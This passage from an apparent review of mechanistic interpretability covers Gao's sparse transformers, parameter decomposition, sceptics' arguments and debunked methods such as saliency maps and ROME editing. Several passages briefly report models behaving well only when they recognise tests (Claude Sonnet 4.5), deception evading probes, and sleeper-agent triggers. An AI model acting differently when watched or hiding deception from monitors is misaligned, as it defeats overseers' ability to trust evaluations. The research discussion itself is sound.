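Some researchers still aim to explain completely how a network works, a goal Nanda gave up on. Leo Gao, who studies interpretability at OpenAI, defends this goal in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He admits that it may be impossible, but considers it a good bet because success would be so valuable and because he thinks researchers can tell whether they are getting closer.

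### Behaving well for the right reasons

Two models can behave identically for different reasons. One might give honest answers because training made it honest, and another because it expects that people would catch it lying. Gao compares telling them apart from the outside to debugging a program with print statements. The programmer learns a little from each statement and builds up a picture that may be wrong. A debugger, which lets the programmer look inside the running program, often exposes several false assumptions at once.

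The reasons a model behaves well also affect whether it will keep behaving well. AGI will probably look very different from current models, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell which changes will break it. Gao likens them to someone who fixes broken software by toggling settings until it runs. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are just hoping the methods last long enough.

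Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests that it recognised is an example. Anthropic exposed the reason for it with simple steering, so finding a bad reason doesn't always take a complete explanation. But the researchers had to suspect that particular reason already. Aiming at complete explanations has its clearest advantage when nobody has guessed what is wrong.

One of the essay's commenters adds that partial tools become less reliable with use. If developers keep changing a model until a probe stops detecting deception, they may produce deception that the probe can't detect. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause instead, and deception might also be harder to hide from a detailed explanation. Nobody can check that last claim yet, because nobody has a complete explanation of a capable model.

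### Tests that every method fails

Nanda lost patience with sparse autoencoders partly because he learned so little from better scores. Gao thinks more informative measures exist. To test the explanation of a feature, a researcher writes down when the feature should be active, replaces its real activations with those the description predicts, and checks whether the model still performs as well. For circuits, Gao favours *causal scrubbing*, in which a researcher swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent and replaces the activations of parts it treats as irrelevant with their activations on any other text. If the explanation is right, neither change should hurt the model's performance.

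Every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests Gao's team can devise. He finds this encouraging, because the field has plenty of room to improve and doesn't need a perfect definition of understanding before it starts. But researchers can't use a test that every method fails to rank today's methods, so they rely on weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time. Gao concedes that this creates a bad incentive, since a paper that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than earlier papers that met weaker ones.

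Gao cites as evidence of progress a 2022 study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit that picks "Mary" contained more than two dozen attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Each head has 64 channels, and the study did not try to explain the MLP layers. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, because the 2022 study examined an existing model while Gao's team trained new ones to be easy to interpret. Gao acknowledges this difference but guesses that his methods will extend to existing models.

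### Training networks with few connections

In an ordinary, or *dense*, network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has a great many connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. They then looked for circuits as follows:

1. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.
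2. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.
3. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. They froze every other part at its average activation over the training data.
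4. They counted the connections between the parts that remained.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well overall. When the researchers froze the circuits and left everything else running, the models did the tasks badly, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects that a string has opened. Another is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model writes the matching mark.

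Gao and colleagues' explanation of how a model closes lists predicted mistakes that ordinary test cases could easily have missed. The model must write one closing bracket for a simple list and two for a list inside another. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. This method ought to fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and anything else as 0, two opening brackets among 10 items average 0.2, but two among 40 average only 0.05, less than the 0.1 produced by one bracket among 10. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the full model write two brackets after a simple list by putting extra opening brackets in a comment beforehand.

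The researchers chose the three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day working through each by hand. Even the bracket circuit is less isolated than its diagram suggests. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out have another 1,217. The circuits also don't fully pass causal scrubbing, which gives a part values from other texts and is a stronger test than freezing it at its average.

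Sparser models, which have more zero weights, predicted code less well than denser models of the same total size. Gao and colleagues could improve both prediction and readability by making the network larger without adding nonzero weights, but they struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better software could narrow this gap but not close it, because AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. The researchers therefore don't expect to train a readable frontier model this way.

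### Taking the parameters apart

Parameter decomposition avoids that drawback by starting from a trained network. Its supporters reason that the parameters carry out the computation and that activations are only its results. Early versions worked only on toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced a first method that needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced the next version, which was the first to handle a whole language model.

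A network stores its parameters in matrices, or tables of numbers. The method rewrites each matrix W as a sum of simple components:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each component measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction v and writes that amount of u to the output. Δ is whatever the components fail to cover. A matrix has endlessly many decompositions of this kind, so the researchers look for one in which the model needs only a few components for any given word and can do without the rest. A second network estimates each component's importance for each word, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (it must stay). Training then pursues five aims:

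1. The model's output should barely change when the researchers turn down unimportant components at random.
2. It should barely change even when a program searches for the most damaging way to turn them down.
3. Few components should be important for any one word.
4. Each component should be important for few words overall.
5. The components should add up to the original parameters, so that Δ is small.

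The second aim is the main advance on the earlier version. Suppose one component raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so they look irrelevant, but removing only one changes it by 5. A decomposition could also contain a separate component for every passage in the training data. These components would reproduce every output when run one at a time, without explaining anything, but they would interfere with one another when several were active. Components that survive removal in any combination should also let researchers merge explanations of single sentences into an explanation of the whole model.

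Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed about 28 million of the 67 million parameters in a four-layer model, leaving out the tables that convert words to and from numbers. They found about 10,000 active components, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for each word. Many components have recognisable roles. Components in the attention layers usually span several heads, which are hard to untangle with other methods.

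The decomposition is still far from a full explanation. Using only the components marked as important, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. The decomposition withstands a 20-step search for damaging combinations fairly well, but a 160-step search wrecks its output. The researchers don't think perfect resistance is desirable, since a determined search can exploit harmless noise, but they want much more than they have. Withstanding such a search can also require a much larger circuit. The researchers found a 14-component circuit that predicts a closing angle bracket, but it failed completely when the program searched for damaging combinations. A circuit they built to withstand the search, for a very similar prediction, needed 162 components.

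They also edited one component by hand so that the model would finish emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes a more striking edit in *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in which adjusting selected components made a language model forget German but not Dutch.

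### From small models to frontier models

Neither programme has come near a complete explanation of a frontier model. The largest model that parameter decomposition has covered in full so far has 67 million parameters. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reached larger models by decomposing one matrix at a time, including one from Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. They also tested Bushnaq and colleagues' method on a matrix from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B. An AI judge was given four texts that activated a component and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time with Bushnaq and colleagues' method, no better than chance, and 62% of the time with Cao and colleagues' own method.

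Cao and colleagues' method learns from the matrix's output, not from the model's final answer many layers later, and ties each component to a feature in the activations. The resulting components are easier to read in large models. But the researchers dropped the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, which was supposed to make the components faithful, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects.

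Gao responds to the problem of scale by arguing that small models can teach researchers what to look for in larger ones. If networks of all sizes reuse the same kinds of circuit, fully understanding a model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would make GPT-2 easier to understand, and so on for larger models. The shared weakness in counting brackets mildly supports this. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. They suggest bridging a frontier model only for a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining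 everything.

Another of the essay's commenters doubts that even a successful programme could reach its stated goal, because models absorb more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would run into Nanda's problem of proving that something is absent from a model. The commenter asks why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic if researchers settle for explanations that are merely much more reliable than today's. The commenter still wants people to pursue most of these projects, so the disagreement is mostly about what researchers should promise.

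### Whether AI agents can do the work in time

The supporter who warned that partial tools become less useful over time calls an ambitious project promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, "plus maybe lots of AI labour". If AGI arrives within a few years, the case for such projects depends heavily on that AI labour.

Balsam thinks interpretability suits AI agents unusually well, because it consists of forming hypotheses about a very complicated system and testing them with quick experiments. He has a product to promote, since Goodfire sells a research agent, Silico, for $1,000 a month, a price it says covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week. But automation is clearly needed. Bushnaq and colleagues traced only a few behaviours by hand and want to automate the rest. Gao and colleagues expect sparse circuits to help with automation by giving agents simpler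 parts to describe.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried this on single weights. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. For each weight, an AI model then wrote up to 100 short programs describing those places. The best description passed if it accounted for most of the weight's effect. The researchers checked this first on the text the AI had seen, then more strictly on ten samples of new text.

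| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on the original text | Passed the strict test on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, and the agents did work that no human team could do weight by weight. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still lacked a reliable description, and a description covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. For Pythia-70m, nearly all the descriptions that looked right on the original text failed the strict test. Because agents can produce huge numbers of plausible explanations, automated research will be only as reliable as the tests that filter them, which makes Gao's unsaturated measures more important.

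Agents also speed up the development of new models, so interpretability research may not catch up even if it gets faster. No amount of labour will help if the explanations people want do not exist. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, writing that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

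## The sceptics' case: the effort is misdirected

Some sceptics expect capable models to be too complex to describe simply. Others doubt that interpretability would make AI much safer even if it succeeded, or that it helps anyone build better models. A discovery that answers one of these doubts may not answer the others.

### Whether people could use an explanation of a large model

A month after Amodei's essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published by the online magazine AI Frontiers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They start from how scientists study other complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Behaviour in such systems arises from countless weak interactions, so scientists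 look for patterns at a higher level. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI models are systems of this kind, and that their power comes from their complexity.

Sceptics also doubt that an advanced model can be compressed into an explanation short enough to fit in a person's short-term memory. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If so short a text captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A looser summary might keep the main patterns, but it would drop the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the dangerous ones.

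This is a good argument against a single short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker one against short explanations of particular behaviours. Lindsey and colleagues' account of the Dallas prompt fits in a sentence, and it held up when they tested it. Gao and colleagues' work on closing brackets showed that short explanations do not always miss rare cases.

But the bracket model was tiny, and its makers had trained it to be readable. The Dallas example is also messier than it looks. In one version of the experiment, the researchers replaced Texas with China by multiplying the China features by 8 and the Texas features by −2. A commenter on the forum post *SAE vs. RepE* points out that multiplying the Texas features by 0 should have been enough if those features had cleanly captured Texas.

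The compression argument is therefore an empirical claim, and nobody has settled it for large models. Finding an explanation of some important behaviour in a frontier model that was short enough for people to use, and that correctly predicted rare cases the researchers had not seen, would weaken it considerably. Repeated failures to find one would make the claim more plausible but could not prove it. The opposite hypothesis, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand, needs the same kind of evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from that hypothesis in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

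Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to the field's record. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, from pictures of what neurons respond to through to sparse autoencoders, and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". This argument is empirical too, but the verdict depends on what counts as a return and which starting date is used. Their "more than a decade" includes older work on image classifiers, while the attempt to reverse-engineer whole language models is much younger. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, thinks Nanda's team gave that attempt only about four years when it might need 40, or even 400 (*Methodological disaster zone*, his 2026 notes to a rap about the field's methods). Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote before Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests and before the Jacobian lens, and Cammarata now disputes the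 old evidence that many neurons are unreadable.

Their alternative is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this has made models more honest and harder to trick. They argue for working at this level partly because models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. That shows that models have spare capacity, but it doesn't show that the parts explain little, because a part can contribute to a model's behaviour even if other parts can compensate when it is removed.

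Representation engineering is a form of interpretability, close to the probes and steering that pragmatists use. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to shrink only the work that reverse-engineers models from neurons and circuits upwards. They would let some of it continue, but would plan on the assumption that it will fail. People can share their premises without accepting this judgement about where to spend effort. For example, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also object that studying a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, but they recommend mechanistic interpretability as the remedy.

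Neither Hendrycks nor Hiscott appears to have publicly changed position by late 2026.

### Why a list of features would not show that a model is safe

Some safety researchers raised a different objection well before 2025. In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a long reply to Nanda's list of 20 ways the field might reduce the risks from AI. Segerie deliberately overstated his claims to provoke debate. His central claim was that whatever safety researchers want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He expected that if a company discovered its model was deceptive, ordinary prompting would have played a large part in the discovery.

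His main target was *enumerative safety*, the idea that researchers could list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous capabilities or intentions. Segerie called this "doomed from the start" and gave several reasons:

- A feature is not dangerous or safe in itself. One that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a model that would misuse a gun, or to one that helps guards spot them.
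- Dangerous abilities, such as hacking, are made of ordinary parts. A model that understands its own situation probably has features for the date, its location and what its users need. Removing those would make it less useful.
- Nobody has a precise definition of a feature. If models store features in superposition, checking neurons one at a time isn't enough, and checking every combination of neurons would take an impossible amount of computing.
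- A model can behave deceptively because of how its parts interact with one another and with the world, even if no single part looks suspicious.
- Researchers had already used automatic tools to label the neurons of image models, and this had not changed how anyone made those models safer.

Sparse autoencoders have since weakened the third reason, because they turn an unmanageable space of combinations into a list of features. They do less to weaken the second and fourth. The 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet form about 450 trillion pairs, and a dangerous ability might depend on many more than two features.

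The first reason is the strongest, but it applies to a list of what a model *can* represent, and researchers learn more from a record of which features are active while the model acts. Any capable model can represent the concept "fictional", but the word's appearance in the Jacobian lens readout during the blackmail test suggested that Sonnet 4.5 doubted the scenario. Such a readout can reveal a problem without a complete list of features, but it can't prove that there are no problems, as enumerative safety was meant to do.

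Segerie has changed his mind in public more than the other sceptics discussed here. Around January 2025 he went through his own post claim by claim, giving a rough probability that each had been right. He wrote that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and that enumerative safety might conceivably succeed one day. He withdrew his warning that useful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish because it would make AI more capable, and he wrote that he should have given more credit to understanding models for its own sake. He also softened his claim that using interpretability to audit models for deception was "out of reach", saying instead that audits were much simpler without it.

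He objected mostly to the list itself. He wrote that sparse autoencoders reproduce activations so imperfectly that a model rebuilt from their features would be much worse than the original. They might also miss behaviour that doesn't occur in the text used to train them. He gave the example of a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. If the trigger is absent from the autoencoder's training text, Segerie expects the autoencoder to find no feature for the deception. Researchers could test that prediction, and a method that reliably exposed hidden triggers without being given them would answer much of his criticism.

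His central claim can also be refuted, by showing that an internal method handles a real problem better than the alternatives. When he wrote his review, he could not name a mechanistic technique that had done this outside toy models. Anthropic later steered Sonnet 4.5 and exposed misbehaviour that its usual tests had missed, which is a partial counterexample. But the steering required neither a list of features nor a reverse-engineered circuit, and in 2023 Segerie had wondered whether steering counted as interpretability.

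Some of the dispute is about priorities, which experiments alone can't settle. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to the post that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of neural networks. His argument supports doing some of this research but doesn't establish how much. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the field. Segerie still believes that tests for dangerous capabilities, public demonstrations and work on regulation have done more for safety. He has since co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, whose online textbook includes a version of his argument in *Critiques of Interpretability*.

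### Whether analysis improves models

Many machine-learning researchers ask for a more immediate result, a better model. Potts (2025) collects and answers their objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He wrote it for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic in August 2025, and reports that interpretability researchers are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to outright dismissal. He is defending his own field, so the sceptics might put their case more forcefully than he does.

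Some sceptics tell Potts that understanding is impossible, either because the best models will always be the hardest to interpret or because faithful explanations become useless as models grow more complex. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. The comparison is fair for experiments, but people did not design the mechanisms inside a network, any more than those inside a cell. Biology has also made great progress without a complete explanation of any animal, so the comparison supports partial understanding more than it supports Gao's goal. Potts accepts that current methods may be the wrong ones.

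Others say that analysis is overrated because AI is a branch of engineering, which advances by trying things and keeping what works. Milder sceptics say that theory can wait, because researchers currently learn more from experiments for the same money. Potts answers that engineers who reject theory are like structural engineers who see no need for models of wind. He and the milder sceptics disagree mostly over timing, so he may be right about the long run and they about next year. The effort diverted is small in any case, about one paper in 200 at the leading AI conferences in 2025.

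The complaint that interpretability research leads to no improvements is easier to check. Potts gives several counterexamples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for visualising an image classifier to find a design that set a new record. The discovery of induction heads led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to the standard design of language models. Potts notes that sceptics can make the complaint true by definition if they call every improvement engineering. But he also counts informal studies of how networks behave as interpretability research, because he thinks every major innovation depends on them. This makes his case look stronger than it is, since under such a broad definition the complaint could hardly ever be true.

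*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that doesn't depend on chosen examples. Mosbach and colleagues built a citation network of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences on language processing, covering 2018 to 2023. They then examined 456 papers from outside interpretability that had drawn heavily on one of the field's ten most-cited papers. Over 33% of the 456 proposed new methods, so the claim that nothing comes of interpretability research is false. But interpretability research had strongly influenced 22 of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the field, fewer than half, and Mosbach and colleagues conclude that it probably wasn't driving the most influential work.

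They also surveyed 138 people in language processing, most of whom did not work on interpretability. Respondents generally thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower but still possible without interpretability research. They rated it least important for the engineering of large language models, where 31% said it was not important at all.

These results support a moderate version of the sceptics' complaint, with some reservations. Mosbach and colleagues included any research aimed at a deeper understanding of language systems, even if it didn't examine their internals. They left out the machine-learning conferences and blogs where much mechanistic work appears. An automatic tool classified which citations were influential, and people who care about interpretability may have been more likely to answer the survey. The data also predate most of the work on sparse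 autoencoders and circuit tracing.

A last objection comes from the *Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods that improve with more computing power eventually beat systems built on human knowledge. If interpretability leads researchers to hand-build improvements, larger and simpler models should soon overtake them. Potts denies that the improvements have to be of that kind, and gives the example of how language models keep track of word order. Early models gave each position in a text its own fixed code, which worked badly for long texts. Researchers found this weakness by studying what models had learned, and designed codes that scaled better. These helped make today's very long prompts possible.

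The example shows that analysis can remove an obstacle to scaling without adding human knowledge about language. One example can't show how often this will happen, and Potts calls the research interpretability only "in a broad sense". Segerie has made the same objection to a newer design based on an interpretability finding, doubting that the design would survive the Bitter Lesson. Developers can find out by testing whether such improvements still help when training much larger models.

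Potts concedes the most on safety, where he had no success story to offer in 2025. He still defended the field in 2026, arguing in his June notes that it is in no worse shape than other areas of AI, whose researchers worry less about their methods. He regrets that the DeepMind team's change of course made many people around him more sceptical of the whole field. But according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, he told MIT Technology Review in October that Cammarata's case for readable neurons was little more than a hunch.

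## Do published explanations survive later tests?

Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the field partly by its disappointments. Researchers have documented five false starts well enough to show what went wrong. The false starts concern pictures of important pixels, attention weights, the meanings of single neurons, a method for editing facts, and patches to a single direction in activation space. In each case, a later test undermined part of the original claim but not all of it.

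### Saliency maps that barely depended on the model

A *saliency map* marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses gradients, which measure how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers developed many refinements, often guided by visual appeal. Guided Backpropagation, for example, discards negative values while working back through the network, and its maps neatly trace the bird's outline.

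Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, checked whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They ran two tests:

1. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the maps at each stage.
2. They shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. On new images, the network with shuffled labels could only guess.

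A map that explains what a network has learned should change greatly in both tests. Plain gradient maps did, as did the coarser maps that GradCAM produces from a late layer. Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid called Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps even when every parameter was random.

Results were harder to judge for some other methods, which multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value. After the researchers randomised the top layers, the positive and negative values in these maps no longer matched the originals, but a person could still make out the bird because of the multiplication. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, the blank background has the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape shows up even if the gradient is pure noise.

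Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. People had seen the outline of a bird and assumed that the network was using it. This mistake could matter in medicine. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

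Gradients and GradCAM passed the tests, but passing shows only that a map depends on the model, not that it explains the decision correctly. The tests are still in use. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the parameter test to its own maps, which change considerably when the weights are random.

### The dispute over attention weights

An attention layer gives each word a weight and passes on a weighted average of the words' activations. The weights are easy to display as a heat map over the text, and many papers presented them as showing which words led to a prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this claim on models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time.

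Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention ranked words in the same order as two other measures, the gradient and the effect of deleting each word. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, attention scored about 0.37 against gradients on film reviews and only about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste", but they found other weights that emphasised "was" and produced the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They got similar results for many other texts, and argued that a heat map of attention weights could not show why the model made its decision.

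There were exceptions. When a model predicted from hospital records that a patient had diabetes, shifting its attention to other words changed the prediction, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied six months later in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with other measures but not the experiment with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model unchanged, which does not show that any trained model would attend this way. Finding altered weights that preserve the prediction is also easy, because an average film review has 179 weights and the model reduces them to one number.

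Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained entire models to make the same predictions as the originals while attending to different words. This worked, although the attention weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace had suggested. They then gave various sets of these weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the alternative weights explained the predictions as well as the originals did, they should have been as useful to this network. The scores below combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

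| Weights given to the simpler network | Film reviews | Diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Taken from the original attention model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Taken from the model trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. The alternative weights also did badly on a third dataset, but they matched the originals on a fourth, about anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that models with fixed, equal weights did almost as well as models with learned attention on two news-sorting tasks from the earlier experiments, so results on those tasks could not settle anything about attention.

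Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Attention can supply a plausible reason for a prediction, and a second plausible reason does not make the first one false. But the two papers largely agree that someone who wants the one faithful account of how the model reached its answer should not rely on attention weights. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reached a similar view through separate experiments, in which attention was a noisy guide to importance and gradients were often a better one.

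Later researchers moved away from a general verdict on attention as an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes work arguing that its value depends heavily on the task. The 2019 figures come from small recurrent networks, so they cannot be applied directly to today's language models, which have many attention layers. By 2026, Barez and colleagues recounted the dispute as part of the field's history. Recent circuit studies usually treat attention as one step among several. For instance, Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit includes what the attention head copies as well as which tokens it attends to.

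### One neuron with three apparent meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on Google's language model BERT. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meanings of various songs. This suggested that the neuron detected questions about songs.

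The researchers then ran the same model on other texts. The neuron's top examples from Wikipedia were sentences that described historical events and began with a date. Its top examples from novels showed characters pulling something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each collection alone would have supported a confident label, but a different one.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how the sentences had been chosen. Two annotators examined each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets chosen with a random direction in activation space, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, the 80% figure is not good evidence that individual neurons are meaningful. Across the four collections of text, a neuron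 had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The geometry of the activations accounts for much of this. BERT places similar sentences near one another, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region are therefore likely to be close together, and so to resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Similarly, the northernmost towns of Italy have a lot in common, as do the northernmost towns of Brazil, but no one could infer what "north" means from either set of similarities. The annotators' habits also contributed, as one found a pattern in 56% of sets and another in 92%.

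Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often common words appeared as the activation of a neuron in BERT rose. In any single collection of text, roughly a quarter of the neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four collections, which is still far above chance because the same coincidence would have to occur in each one. BERT therefore has some directions with a consistent meaning, though far fewer than one collection would suggest.

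Later work has tried to guard against the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) focuses on neurons that predict a particular next word and takes its examples from a mix of text sources. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text. Cammarata's claim about readable neurons has since reopened the wider question.

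### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The most instructive case is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model stores a fact, then tested their answer by changing the fact there. They located facts by *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They first give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown", and it predicts "Seattle". They then run the same words again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. If restoring one activation from the first run makes "Seattle" likely again, that activation carried information about the fact.

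They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last word piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The MLP layers contributed much more at this position than the attention layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

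To edit a fact, they treated part of an MLP layer as a lookup table. Its matrix W receives a list of numbers k, the key, which represents the subject. It returns another list, Wk, which represents what the model knows about that subject. In the example that Nanda gave Wiblin, the aim is to make the model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key for "Eiffel Tower", k\*, by averaging the layer's activations at the end of the name over a number of short random introductions.
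2. Search for an output, v\*, that would make the model say "Rome" when asked for the tower's city. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. Change the matrix so that this key returns the new output:

W(new) = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and is included to limit the damage to other entries. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves Wk\* + v\* − Wk\*, which is v\*. The layer now returns the "Rome" output for the Eiffel Tower.

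The edit also changed the model's answers to related questions. Nanda said that the edited model gave train directions to Rome when asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

Meng and colleagues also tested their editing method on thousands of false facts. After an edit, the model preferred the new answer in 100% of cases, and in 96% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, it still preferred the true answer 75% of the time, close to the 78% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that figure to 40% because the new answer spread to similar subjects much more often. The edits worked best in the middle layers and at the end of the subject's name, the locations causal tracing had identified. The researchers took this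 as evidence that they had an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

### A louder record

The results fit another explanation equally well, which is that the edit overrode the original fact without removing it. In Wiblin's interview, Nanda compared the model's factual memory to a database. An editor could replace the record that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris, or leave it there and add ten records for Rome to outweigh it. Either change makes the model say "Rome" and reason accordingly.

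The mathematics allows for the second possibility, because the edit replaces the output of one layer and leaves the others alone. Suppose five layers each add 1 point to the score for "Paris", and an edit to one of them removes its point and adds 10 for "Rome". "Rome" then wins by 10 to 4, although most of the original information remains. The search for v\* rewards anything that makes "Rome" likely, and it doesn't keep the new signal close to the strength of an ordinary fact.

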